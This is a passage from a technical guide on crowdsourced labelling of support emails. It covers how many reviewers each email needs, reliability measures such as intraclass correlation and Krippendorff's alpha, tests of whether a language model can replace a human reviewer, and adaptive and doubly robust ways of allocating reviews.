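Alternatively, the company can ask the reviewers of a random sample of the silences for an explicit answer. Suppose 1,000 requests for review produce 60 corrections and 940 silences. The company picks 100 of the silences at random, and the reviewers change 9 of the labels. This implies about 85 further corrections among all the silences, with a standard error of about 27. The estimate doesn't depend on why people stayed silent, or on whether they were all busy on the same day. But nearly everyone in the sample has to answer, and the answers may still contain the reviewers' usual mistakes. If the company hides the classifier's label when it asks,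 reviewers at least can't accept that label by default a second time.

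## Measuring how results depend on the number of reviewers

Explicit answers also let a company measure how much its labels depend on M, the number of people who review each email. The company needs one batch of emails that everyone labels. It can then hide some of those labels to see what it would have concluded with fewer reviewers.

### Redrawing reviewers from a dense sample

For a pool of 15 reviewers, the procedure is:

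1. Pick a random sample of emails, say 200, and ask all 15 people to label every one without seeing the classifier's label or each other's answers.
2. Choose a reference to score against, such as an expert's labels.
3. For each email, draw M reviewers and hide the other labels.
4. Run the aggregation method on the labels that remain, as the live system would.
5. Record how many labels match the reference, both overall and for each label separately, and how many differ from those of the previous draw.
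6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several hundred times for each M, and plot the averages against M.

Suppose that the 15 reviewers split 14 to 1 on 120 of the emails, 12 to 3 on 50 and 9 to 6 on 30. By majority vote of the whole panel, 40 of the 200 emails are complaints and the rest are queries. Complaints are harder to recognise, so 20 of the 40 are among the emails that split 9 to 6, and each of the other two groups contains 10. With majority vote as the aggregation method and the full-panel label as the reference, the averages approach these values:

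| | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 5 | M = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the reference | 0.850 | 0.929 | 0.951 | 0.965 |
| Complaints that match the reference | 0.733 | 0.809 | 0.851 | 0.885 |
| Labels that differ between two draws | 0.227 | 0.105 | 0.072 | 0.053 |

Five reviewers look good enough overall, but they miss 15% of the complaints. The third row is useful because it can be computed without a reference. At M = 5, about 85% of the changes come from the 30 emails on which reviewers split 9 to 6, so the company could send those to an expert instead of adding reviewers to every email.

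With more than two labels, the company should average each label's score over the draws before picking the worst one. The lowest of several noisy numbers tends to be too low, so picking the worst label within each draw would exaggerate the problem.

Averaging scores over many draws of reviewers removes the random variation from who reviewed each email, but not from which emails are in the sample. For the 40 complaints at M = 5, a score from a single draw has a standard error of about 0.06. Averaging over many draws reduces this to about 0.02, and only more complaints would reduce it further.

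The draws should also copy the way the live system chooses reviewers. If it sends "finance" emails to the accounts team, the company should draw from that team for those emails, then repeat with random draws from the whole pool. The gap between the two curves shows how much routing improves or worsens the results at the same M. This comparison only works if all the teams labelled the whole sample, including emails they would never normally see.

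Two groups drawn independently from a pool of 15 reviewers will often share members. That is realistic if these 15 are the only people who will ever review the mail. If they represent a larger or changing workforce, the two groups should not overlap. On an email that splits the pool 9 to 6, two independently drawn groups of seven give different labels 36% of the time, while two groups of seven with no shared members do so 46% of the time.

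### Choosing the reference

Expert answers are the natural reference for questions of fact, because comparing labels with them measures accuracy directly. Using the full-panel label instead inflates agreement, because the drawn reviewers are part of the panel. If all 15 people label emails by tossing a coin, the majority of a random five matches the majority of all 15 on 71% of emails. It would match the majority of the other ten on 50%, with ties settled by another toss.

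The reference panel should therefore exclude the drawn reviewers and be the same size for every M. With a pool of 15, the company can set aside a random seven as the reference panel and draw up to seven from the remaining eight, with a new split each time. The scores will be lower because the reference panel makes mistakes too. If reviewers are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the majority of five is right on 84% of emails but matches the majority of seven others on only 75%.

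For subjective questions, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend scoring a label against one reviewer at a time and averaging the scores, instead of scoring it against a panel majority. A mistake on an email that nearly everyone agrees about then lowers the score more than a mistake on one that divides people. They recommend the same method for factual questions if mistakes on obvious items do more harm than mistakes on borderline ones. No label can score 1 on this measure when reviewers disagree. In the example, even the full panel's label would score 0.85.

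If the question is factual and all mistakes are equally harmful, Resnick and colleagues recommend getting true labels for at least some of the items. They find no theoretically justified way to score against human labels without any true labels. They prove that no fixed panel size always gives the same score as true labels would. In one of their counterexamples, scoring against a single rater's labels ranks two classifiers correctly, but scoring against a panel of three reverses their order.

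The curve also shows how good the classifier is. Resnick and colleagues plot the score of human panels of increasing size and find the smallest panel that beats the classifier. They call the size of this panel the classifier's rater equivalence. If single reviewers score 0.85, groups of three score 0.93 and the classifier scores 0.90, the classifier is better than one reviewer but not as good as three. The reference must leave out the drawn reviewers, since otherwise their agreement with themselves raises the panels' scores but not the classifier's. A poor aggregation method also makes the classifier look better than it is, because it lowers the panels' scores.

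### Holding items or total reviews fixed

The procedure above keeps the number of emails at 200, so the number of reviews grows from 200 at M = 1 to 1,400 at M = 7. This shows how extra reviewers affect the labels of a given set of emails. A company with a fixed budget can label fewer emails if it uses more reviewers per email, so it should compare values of M while holding the total number of reviews fixed. With 600 reviews, it could label 200 emails at M = 3 or 120 at M = 5.

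Majority vote has the same expected accuracy whether the organiser fixes the number of emails or the total number of reviews. The accuracy of methods that learn each reviewer's reliability also depends on r, the number of emails per reviewer. If the organiser keeps the same 200 emails, r rises with M, from 13 at M = 1 to 40 at M = 3 and 93 at M = 7. If Dawid–Skene then improves as M rises, the organiser can't tell whether the cause is more reviewers per email or more evidence about each reviewer. Fixing the total number of reviews keeps r at 40 for every M.

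Neither version matches a live system in which 15 people have reviewed 10,000 emails at M = 3, because r is 2,000 in that system. The dense sample would therefore make Dawid–Skene look worse than it is. To avoid this, the company can estimate the confusion matrices from the live reviews and use the dense sample only to score the resulting labels.

### Reliability when different people rate each item

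Without a reference, the company can still measure how consistently reviewers tell one item from another. The usual tool is the intraclass correlation, of which Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, distinguish six forms. The form for sparse feedback is the one-way intraclass correlation, which assumes that a different random set of k people rates each item. It splits every rating into three parts:

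rating = overall average + the item's departure from it + everything else.

When each item has different reviewers, the reviewers' habits can't be separated from error, so "everything else" includes both. The one-way correlation is the share of total variance that comes from differences between items. It is also the correlation between the ratings two random people give the same item.

The estimate needs two quantities. B is k times the variance of the items' average ratings, and W is the average variance among ratings of the same item. Then

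reliability of one rating = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W),

reliability of the average of k ratings = (B − W) / B.

Shrout and Fleiss give an example in which six items have four ratings each, with B = 11.24 and W = 6.26. The reliability is 0.17 for one rating and 0.44 for the average of four.

If the same four reviewers rated all six items, other forms of the intraclass correlation apply, and for the same numbers they give 0.29 or 0.71 for one rating. The 0.71 figure excludes the differences between reviewers who rate consistently higher or lower, which is reasonable if the same reviewers always rate everything. When reviewers change from item to item, a strict reviewer lowers the ratings of some items and not others, so a company that quoted 0.71 would considerably overstate the reliability of its ratings.

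Many real systems fall between these cases, because the same people return in different combinations. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark point out in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that older guidelines don't discuss such designs. The simple variance formulas are also awkward to apply when ratings are missing. In *How to estimate intraclass correlation coefficients for interrater reliability* (2025), ten Hove and colleagues compared three ways of fitting a statistical model instead. They preferred maximum likelihood estimation of a random-effects model, which has separate variance terms for items and reviewers, and they supply R code for it.

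### Predicting the effect of more reviewers

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability ρ of one:

reliability of k = k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

| One reviewer | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Solving for k gives the number of reviewers needed for a target reliability. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.40, reaching 0.80 takes six reviewers. Shrout and Fleiss advise using the lower end of the confidence interval from a pilot study, not the estimate itself. If the lower end is 0.30, reaching 0.80 takes ten reviewers.

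Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the Spearman–Brown formula on WordSim-353, a dataset in which 13 people rated how similar the two words are in each of 353 pairs. A single rating had a reliability of 0.590, and the average of 13 had a reliability of 0.950. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair on Mechanical Turk. For each k from 1 to 13, they averaged k ratings per pair from each set and measured how well the two sets of averages agreed. Agreement rose from 0.574 at k = 1 to 0.940 at k = 13. The formula's predictions closely matched this curve even when based on only two ratings per pair, so a small pilot may be enough to predict the effect of many more reviewers.

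The formula applies to averages on a numerical scale. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, so the company has to measure their reliability by redrawing reviewers from the pool. It can draw two groups of M reviewers with nobody in common, take each group's majority label for each item, and calculate the agreement between the two sets of labels, corrected for chance. With a pool of 15 reviewers, M can be at most 7.

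Both papers recommend reporting the reliability of one rating alongside that of the group. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which the average rating of 30 observers had a reliability of 0.90, while that of a single observer was below 0.30. The study's conclusions were about how individuals perceive warmth, so the single-observer figure was the relevant one.

### Krippendorff's alpha

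Labels such as "finance" and "HR" have no numerical scale. Krippendorff's alpha handles them, along with any number of reviewers and missing ratings:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when reviewers agree no more than they would by chance. The correction for chance can be large. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two people agree on six of ten yes-or-no items, but alpha is only 0.095 because both mostly answer "no".

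Missing ratings need no special treatment, since alpha uses only the pairs of ratings that exist. An item with m ratings contains m(m − 1) pairs, counting each pair in both directions, and each pair gets a weight of 1/(m − 1). The item's total weight is therefore m, so an item with ten ratings counts five times as much as an item with two, rather than 45 times as much. Items with a single rating are excluded because they contain no pairs.

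Krippendorff works through a case with four observers, 12 items and five categories, in which 7 of the 48 possible ratings are missing. One item has only one rating, so 40 ratings are usable. The weights of the disagreeing pairs add up to 8, so the observed disagreement is 8/40 = 0.20. Two ratings picked at random from the 40 would differ with probability 0.78. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.78, or about 0.74.

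In the example with 200 emails, a random pair of reviewers agrees 76% of the time, yet alpha is only 0.34, because most emails are queries and reviewers would often agree by chance. Alpha measures agreement between individual reviewers, so adding reviewers makes the estimate more precise but leaves it around 0.34. To measure the reliability of the labels it uses, the company would have to calculate alpha between the majority labels of separate groups of reviewers.

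With one reviewer per item, neither alpha nor the intraclass correlation can be calculated at all.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Reviewers can agree closely and still get many labels wrong. The accountants who shared the payroll habit would have an alpha of 1, even though 11% of their labels were wrong.

Shared mistakes can even make reliability look better. Take the two earlier crowds with 70% accuracy, one with independent errors and one misled by the same subject lines. If both labels are equally common, the two crowds compare as follows:

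| | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of 15 (Spearman–Brown) | Accuracy of the majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.950 |
| Shared misleading emails | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.807 |

The second crowd is more reliable but less accurate. Anything that makes reviewers treat items consistently counts as signal in a reliability coefficient, including a subject line that fools them all.

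Accurate reviewers can also have a low alpha. If two independent reviewers are each right 95% of the time, their alpha is 0.81 when half the emails in a mailbox are complaints. It falls to 0.45 when only 5% are complaints, because chance agreement is much higher. With a fixed cutoff between those values, the reviewers would pass on the first mailbox but fail on the second, even though they are equally accurate on both.

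Matching a reliable panel also does not prove that a classifier is accurate. Resnick and colleagues consider panel labels that are right on 90% of items. A perfect classifier would match 90% of the labels, but so would one that is right on only 80% of items, if it repeated all the panel's mistakes and made as many of its own. Telling the two classifiers apart requires true labels or an assumption about how the errors are related.

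### When the same people rate many items

The usual tests of whether two aggregation methods, or two classifiers, differ by more than chance would produce treat every rating as independent evidence. But if five people supply 200 ratings each and one of them is unusually strict, that strictness affects 200 of the 1,000 ratings. Suppose reviewers differ in how often they answer "complaint", with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. This variation alone gives the estimated share of complaints a standard error of 4.5 points when five people supply all the ratings, and of 0.3 points when 1,000 people supply one each.

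Findings can disappear once an analysis accounts for each annotator's general tendency to rate high or low. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed 13,036 offensiveness ratings by 262 people. An earlier study had reported that ratings depended on characteristics such as the annotator's age, but it had not accounted for this tendency. When Maurer and colleagues did so, none of the characteristics had a clear effect on its own. They suggest that this change may explain why their results differed from the earlier study's, though their analysis also differed in other ways.

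Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters when comparing two AI models. They used bootstrapping, which simulates new datasets by drawing from an existing one with replacement, and they did it in three ways:

- **Whole raters.** Draw items and draw raters, and keep each drawn rater's answers on all the drawn items. This preserves personal habits, but requires that everyone rated everything.
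- **Separate draws for each item.** Draw items, then draw raters afresh for each one. This loses track of who tends to be strict.
- **Batches.** Draw batches of items, then draw items and raters within each batch, and keep the raters together for the whole batch.

They used three datasets. In DICES, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In Toxicity, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments, with the same few people rating each batch of 20. In D3code, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness.

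In each simulation, one draw served as the human reference and another as model A. Model B was like A except that Pandita and colleagues changed a share of its answers at random, 30% in the main results. A should therefore win, and the question is how many ratings it takes to show this. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings. The table gives the smallest budget at which the difference in accuracy was significant (p below 0.05), where accuracy means matching the reference's most common label:

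| Dataset | How raters were drawn | Ratings needed | p-value at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | whole raters | 5,000 | 0.045 |
| DICES | separately for each item | 5,000 | 0.019 |
| Toxicity | in batches | 2,500 | 0.009 |
| Toxicity | separately for each item | 500 | 0.035 |
| D3code | separately for each item | 10,000 | 0.018 |

On DICES, ignoring who gave which rating more than halved the p-value. On Toxicity, accounting for the batches raised the required budget fivefold. The exact factor is uncertain because the study tested only certain budgets, and the requirement could be between 1,000 and 2,500. For three other measures on Toxicity, the required budget only doubled, from 500 to 1,000.

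The effect was stronger when the models were more alike. With 20% of B's answers changed, drawing ratings separately on DICES gave a significant difference in accuracy at 25,000 ratings, but drawing whole raters gave none even at 50,000. A test that ignores the raters could therefore show a significant difference between models that would not appear if the study were repeated with new raters.

Drawing whole raters suits the dense sample of 200 emails, because all 15 people labelled every email. To put error bars on the curve, the company can draw 200 emails and 15 reviewers with replacement, run the redraws on that simulated dataset, and repeat the whole process many times. A reviewer drawn twice acts like two people who always agree, so it also helps to leave out each reviewer in turn and see how far the curve moves. If leaving out one person moves it a lot, the result partly reflects that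 person rather than reviewers in general.

None of the three schemes fits ordinary sparse feedback, in which a few people review each email and these groups differ but overlap. Pandita and colleagues say such data may need further adaptations. Every scheme that tracks individual raters also requires a stable identifier for each one, which public datasets often leave out.

### Testing whether a language model can replace a reviewer

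A company short of reviewers may want to give one of the M places to a language model. Earlier tests of whether this is justified require the same people to label every item. Of the 20 datasets that Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) collected for *ALTRA-TEST*, only four were labelled that way, and seven didn't identify the annotators at all. Their AltRA-Test needs only three or more human labels per item, from anyone:

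1. Draw as many items as the dataset contains, with replacement.
2. For each, draw three of its human labels and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the whole set.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's label, and calculate alpha again.
4. Add a margin of one tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha) to the second alpha, then subtract the first.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

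If the humans' alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56. The margin is wider for subjective tasks, where people agree less.

Omar and colleagues simulated items with four possible labels and known true answers to check whether the test passed the right models. Models more accurate than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate models passed less than 5% of the time. Yes-or-no questions were harder, and the more accurate models passed only 82% of the time even with 200 items.

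To test sparse feedback, they gave each of 200 items six labels and varied the number of items per annotator from 1 to 200, which shrank the pool from 1,200 people to six. At every setting, better models passed at least 98% of the time and worse ones at most 2%. The test never uses annotators' identities, so it runs the same way on all of these designs, but it can't account for one person's habits affecting many items, the problem that Pandita and colleagues found. The mathematical guarantee assumes that items are independent. The simulated annotators favoured different wrong labels but were all equally accurate, so a real pool of six with one careless member could behave worse.

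On the real datasets, Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on star ratings for restaurant reviews and none passing on how persuasive an argument is. Models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110 to pass, so around 100 items are often enough.

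One image dataset had trustworthy true labels, which allowed a direct check. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A pass means the model labels items much as the annotators do, including their shared mistakes. A pass means little when the annotators hardly agree with each other. When alpha was below 0.05, a simulated model that gave random labels passed in most runs, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass overall but fit some groups of annotators poorly. On DICES, four models passed with all the annotators together, but only one passed within each of 13 demographic groups.

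The same test could show whether to count an email classifier's labels as votes alongside the reviewers' labels, provided the reviewers label the test emails without seeing the classifier's labels.

### What a robustness claim should state

A claim that a method works with few reviewers depends on the conditions behind it. The finding that *SURF* is resilient to changes in M, for example, comes from 5 to 15 simulated users, drawn at random from a pool of 15. Difficulties also combine, and a method that copes with few reviewers and with poor reviewers may still fail with a few poor ones. A report should therefore name the hardest combination that the organiser tested, and any likely condition that the tests left out. For the 200 emails, a complete statement would cover these points:

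| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Items (N) | 200 emails, a random sample of one month's mail |
| Pool (K) | 15 support staff |
| Reviewers per item (M) | 1, 3, 5 and 7 |
| Items per reviewer (r) | 13, 40, 67 and 93 on average |
| How reviewers were chosen | At random from the whole pool, separately for each email |
| What reviewers saw | The email, without the classifier's label |
| Aggregation method | Majority vote |
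| Reference | Majority of all 15, including the drawn reviewers |
| What stayed fixed as M changed | The emails; total reviews rose from 200 to 1,400 |
| Result at M = 5 | 95% of labels match the reference; 7% differ between two draws |
| Worst label at M = 5 | Complaints, 85% match |
| Agreement between individual reviewers | Alpha of 0.34 |
| Hardest condition tested | One random reviewer per email, 73% match on complaints |
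| Likely conditions not tested | Reviewers from a single team; reviewers too busy to answer |

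## Using a limited number of reviews

Asking 15 people to label each of 200 emails takes 3,000 reviews. The same number could cover 1,000 emails with three reviewers each, or 3,000 emails with one. The company could also give the work to fewer people, save some reviews for doubtful emails, or train a model to predict how people would label emails they didn't review. The best choice depends on what the labels are for.

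### More items for training

When training a classifier, labeling more items usually helps more than collecting extra reviews of the same items. In 2020, OpenAI trained a model to write summaries by having people choose the better of two. The majority vote of three labelers agreed with the company's researchers on 77% of comparisons, against 72% for a single labeler, yet OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison. With the same number of labels, collecting three per comparison would have covered only a third as many comparisons. Voting also helped less than it would have if the labelers had made their errors independently, which would have raised agreement to 81%.

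*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) cites similar advice from Lin and colleagues (2014), who found that differences between items matter more for training data than differences between responses to the same item.

One reason is that a classifier learns from patterns across many similar items, so one reviewer's slip on one email matters little. Suppose the company wants to know what share of reviewers' answers to a certain kind of email would be "complaint". With N emails and M reviewers per email, the variance of the estimate is

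σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N × M),

where σ_b² is the variance between emails and σ_w² is the variance between answers to the same email. If the total N × M is fixed, the second term stays the same and the first grows with M, so one reviewer per email is best. With 3,000 reviews, σ_b² = 0.09 and σ_w² = 0.12, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points at M = 1, 1.4 points at M = 5 and 2.2 points at M = 15.

This assumes that new emails cost nothing and never run out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes a similar choice about how to allocate calls to a language model on a multiple-choice test. Differences between questions made up 80% of the variance, so the best plan added questions first, then prompt wordings. A plan that could only add questions stopped improving once it had used them all.

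A company that trains on single reviews should still give a small random share of emails to several people, so it can compare reviewers.

### What an evaluation is meant to measure

More items are also better for choosing the more accurate of two classifiers. Suppose one is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the other on 85%, and they disagree on 15%. Reviewers are right 80% of the time and err independently of each other and of the classifiers. If the company scores both classifiers against the reviewers' majority label, 3,000 reviews give these results:

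| Reviewers per email | Emails | Accuracy of the majority label | Measured gap between classifiers (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.800 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.896 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 600 | 0.942 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 200 | 0.996 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

Single reviews shrink the measured gap between the classifiers from 5 points to 3, but the larger number of emails more than makes up for it. Single reviews also make both classifiers look less accurate than they are, at 74% and 71%. If the company needs to know the actual accuracy, it must correct for reviewers' mistakes or pay for a better reference.

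An evaluation needs more reviews per item if it should capture how divided people are. If a large pool splits 80 to 20, two groups of five drawn from it at random will differ in their vote shares by 19 percentage points on average, so a model that reproduced the pool's opinions perfectly would still appear to be 19 points off. Averaging over more items doesn't remove this error, because it averages absolute differences, which don't cancel. With groups of 100, the average difference falls to about 4.5 points.

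Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, tested both kinds of measure in simulations fitted to real ratings. As in the bootstrap study described earlier, model A matched the human raters and model B was a copy with added noise, set to 30% in the main results. Each model gave as many answers per item as the humans did. For every total budget of ratings, and every split between the number of items and the number of ratings per item, they checked whether a statistical test could detect that A was better. The table shows the smallest budget at which the test detected this, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget. "Jobs" is a set of tweets about work, with two different questions asked about them.

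| Dataset | Matching the most common label: total ratings | Ratings per item | Matching the spread of opinion: total ratings | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs (5 labels) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs (12 labels) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

On four of the five datasets, one or two ratings per item were best for matching the most common label. A vote over many answers can even hide B's noise, because B's most common answer is often still right. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) likewise advises practitioners to use more items to measure agreement with the majority and more raters to capture the range of opinion.

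The large numbers of ratings per item shouldn't be taken literally. A budget of 1,000 ratings covers only eight items at 120 ratings each, and a budget of 250 covers one item at 240. That can be enough in a simulation that adds noise to every item, but a real model may do well on most emails and fail on one kind, which eight emails could easily miss. The best split also depended on the statistic. For matching the spread of opinion, one to eight ratings per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals, even though the tests worked best with far more. Pandita and colleagues hadn't checked their recommendations against newly collected ratings.

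Homan and colleagues ran similar simulations for numerical ratings. When they measured how far each model's average rating was from the human average, more ratings per item helped, and even with 1,000 items the test needed at least 25 raters per item. When they counted the items on which model A came closer than model B, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. A small error in an average changes the first measure but often doesn't change which model is closer on an item.

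Both sets of simulations treat ratings of different items as independent. The later bootstrap study by Pandita and colleagues found that tracking who gave which rating can raise the required budget.

### A few busy reviewers or many occasional ones

After the company sets the number of emails and the number of reviewers per email, it can still choose how many different people do the reviewing. If it gives everyone's reviews equal weight, more people are better, because individual habits average out.

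A method that learns each person's reliability needs enough reviews from each person. For 1,000 emails with three reviewers each and a crowd quality of 0.16, each reviewer needs to review at least 21 emails to meet the message-passing threshold, so the company could divide its 3,000 reviews among at most about 140 people.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, studied this trade-off with language models as the judges. Each judge sees two models' answers to a question and picks the better one. The probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

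1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the models' quality scores and γₖ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality. A judge with γₖ near zero chooses almost at random and so has little influence on the ranking. The method estimates the scores and sensitivities together.

Xu and colleagues collected 36,000 comparisons of 45 models by 18 judges, then repeatedly ranked the models using only some of the comparisons and 4, 8, 12 or 16 of the judges. Adding judges could make the ranking less like the one from the full data when there were few comparisons in total, but it improved the ranking when there were many. They explain that, with a fixed total, adding judges leaves fewer comparisons for each, which makes the evidence about each judge noisier. Once every judge has enough comparisons, a larger panel's ranking depends less on any one judge's quirks.

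The evidence for the first half of this pattern is limited. Each result is an average over only five draws, and the drop appears in the correlation of ranks, while Xu and colleagues report that more judges improved the correlation of scores. This may be because closely matched models can swap ranks after a tiny change in their scores. Human reviewers may also differ from one another in different ways than language models do.

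Modelling the judges helped most with a mixed panel of two stronger and six weaker judges. The rank correlation with the full-data ranking was 0.92 with estimated sensitivities and 0.83 when all judges counted equally. This comparison somewhat favours the method, which also produced the full-data ranking. A fairer test used human votes on 20 chatbots and gave correlations of 0.996 and 0.970, respectively. The sensitivity γₖ measures how consistently a judge follows the estimated ranking, so judges with a shared bias could all receive high values even if that ranking is wrong.

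This suggests that an internal team start with a few people who each review many items, and add people as the number of reviews grows. A company that only needs a fair average of its staff's opinions should involve many people from the start.

### Extra reviews for doubtful items

Reviewing every email the same number of times wastes reviews on easy ones. If the first two of three reviewers agree on a label, the third can't change the majority. Stopping there gives the same labels as always asking three people. With reviewers who are right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, it takes 2.4 reviews per email on average. Stopping a vote of five as soon as one label has three votes reduces the average from five to 3.9.

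A company can save more reviews by letting the number per item vary more widely. If it keeps asking until one label leads by four votes, with the same independent reviewers, the result is right 96.7% of the time and takes 9.3 reviews on average. With a fixed number of reviews per item, it would need 19 to reach that accuracy.

Nevertheless, Karger, Oh and Shah proved that even when assignments depend on earlier answers, the number of reviews needed in the worst case is still proportional to (1/q) × log(1/ε), where q is the crowd quality and ε is the target error rate. Halving the reviews, as in the example, is consistent with this result because it changes only the constant factor.

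The result depends on reviewers being transient. On a crowdsourcing site, an organiser may learn that a reviewer is excellent only after they have left, and the next person is another random draw from the crowd. By contrast, a support team has the same people every day, so the company can send doubtful emails to whoever has proved most reliable. Karger, Oh and Shah also assume that all items are equally hard, which removes the other main reason to treat items differently.

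Khetan and Oh dropped that second assumption and found a substantial gain. With a fixed number of reviewers per item, the total number of reviews needed depends on the least clear items. An adaptive scheme decides the clear items early and uses the remaining reviews on the others, so the total depends instead on the average of 1/λ, where λ is an item's clarity.

Suppose 90% of emails have a clarity of 1 and 10% have a clarity of 0.04, so the unclear ones need 25 times as many reviews. If one unit is the number of reviews a clear email needs, giving every email enough reviews for an unclear one takes 25 units per email. The adaptive scheme takes an average of about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4 units, roughly a seventh as many. If all emails were equally clear, the adaptive scheme would have no advantage.

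Some emails will never get a clear verdict, however many people review them. The company therefore needs to limit the number of reviews per email, after which an expert decides or the email keeps a label such as "disputed". Early stopping is the wrong method for measuring how divided the staff are, because it collects the fewest opinions on emails where the first few reviewers happen to agree.

Early agreement can also be wrong. In the earlier example of emails with misleading subject lines, each reviewer mislabels those emails 70% of the time. The first two reviewers then agree on the wrong label 49% of the time, and the company stops asking for more reviews.

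Adaptive assignment also skews simple measures of how often reviewers agree. Someone who receives mostly disputed emails will disagree with colleagues more often and may look careless. The company can avoid this by assigning a fixed number of reviewers to each email in a random sample and comparing reviewers on that sample.

### Predicting what the absent reviewers would say

The text of an email also helps predict how people would label it. If Ann has called nearly every message about late deliveries a complaint, a model can predict her answer to the next one without asking her. Suppose a company trains such a model for each reviewer and wants to estimate what share of the whole pool would choose "complaint".

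Relying on the imitations alone costs no new reviews, but any consistent mistakes they make go straight into the estimate. Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, combine the imitations with a random sample of real reviews. For reviewer i in a pool of K people, let vᵢ be 1 if the reviewer would choose "complaint" and 0 otherwise, let gᵢ be the imitation's prediction of vᵢ, and let hᵢ be the probability of asking the reviewer. Dᵢ is 1 if the company does ask and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

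(1/K) × Σ [gᵢ + (Dᵢ/hᵢ) × (vᵢ − gᵢ)].

The estimate starts with the prediction for everybody. For each person the company asks, it adds the prediction's error multiplied by 1/hᵢ, to account for the people the company didn't ask. The audits of routed email use the same weighting. If the probabilities hᵢ are right, Dᵢ/hᵢ equals 1 on average, so gᵢ cancels and the estimate is right on average even if the imitations are poor. The estimate is also right on average if the imitations are accurate but the probabilities are wrong, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust.

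The imitations affect how much the estimate varies. If reviewers are consistent, so that each vᵢ is fixed, the only randomness is in who is asked. Dᵢ/hᵢ has variance 1/hᵢ − 1, and if the company draws each person independently, the variance of the estimate is

(1/K²) × Σ (1/hᵢ − 1) × (vᵢ − gᵢ)².

Only reviewers whom the model imitates incorrectly contribute to the variance. Without imitations, every gᵢ is 0, so every reviewer who would choose "complaint" contributes. If all the reviewers would choose "complaint" and the model imitates 90% of them correctly, only the remaining 10% contribute, and the variance is a tenth of what it would be without imitations.

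The reduction is smaller when opinion is divided. In a two-way vote, each vote counts as +1 or −1 toward one label's lead over the other, so a wrong prediction is off by 2. With 10% of predictions wrong, the average squared error is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 instead of 1, a 2.5-fold reduction.

The comparison also depends on what the company would otherwise do. The weighted sum without imitations varies partly because the number of people asked varies, a problem that an ordinary vote share doesn't have. For a pool of 20, with about five people asked and imitations wrong for two of the 20, the standard errors are:

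| Reviewers who would choose "complaint" | Weighted sum without imitations | Ordinary share of exactly five votes | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.12 |

The imitations are useful on emails that divide reviewers, where a few votes estimate the whole pool's share poorly. When everyone agrees, any five votes give the right share, and the imitations only add noise.

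Inconsistent reviewers also limit the gain. If Ann would label the same email differently on different days, that variation remains in the estimate no matter how well the model predicts her usual answer.

The method fails if some reviewers can never be asked. For them hᵢ is zero, so nothing corrects their imitations. Suppose routing never sends an email to five of the 20 reviewers, and the imitations wrongly predict "complaint" for three of the five. The estimated share will be 15 percentage points (3/20) too high, however many of the other 15 reviewers the company asks. A very small hᵢ can also make the estimate's variance high, since a reviewer with a 2% chance of being asked gets a weight of 50. Liu and Wang suggest capping the weights, which reduces the variance but adds some bias.

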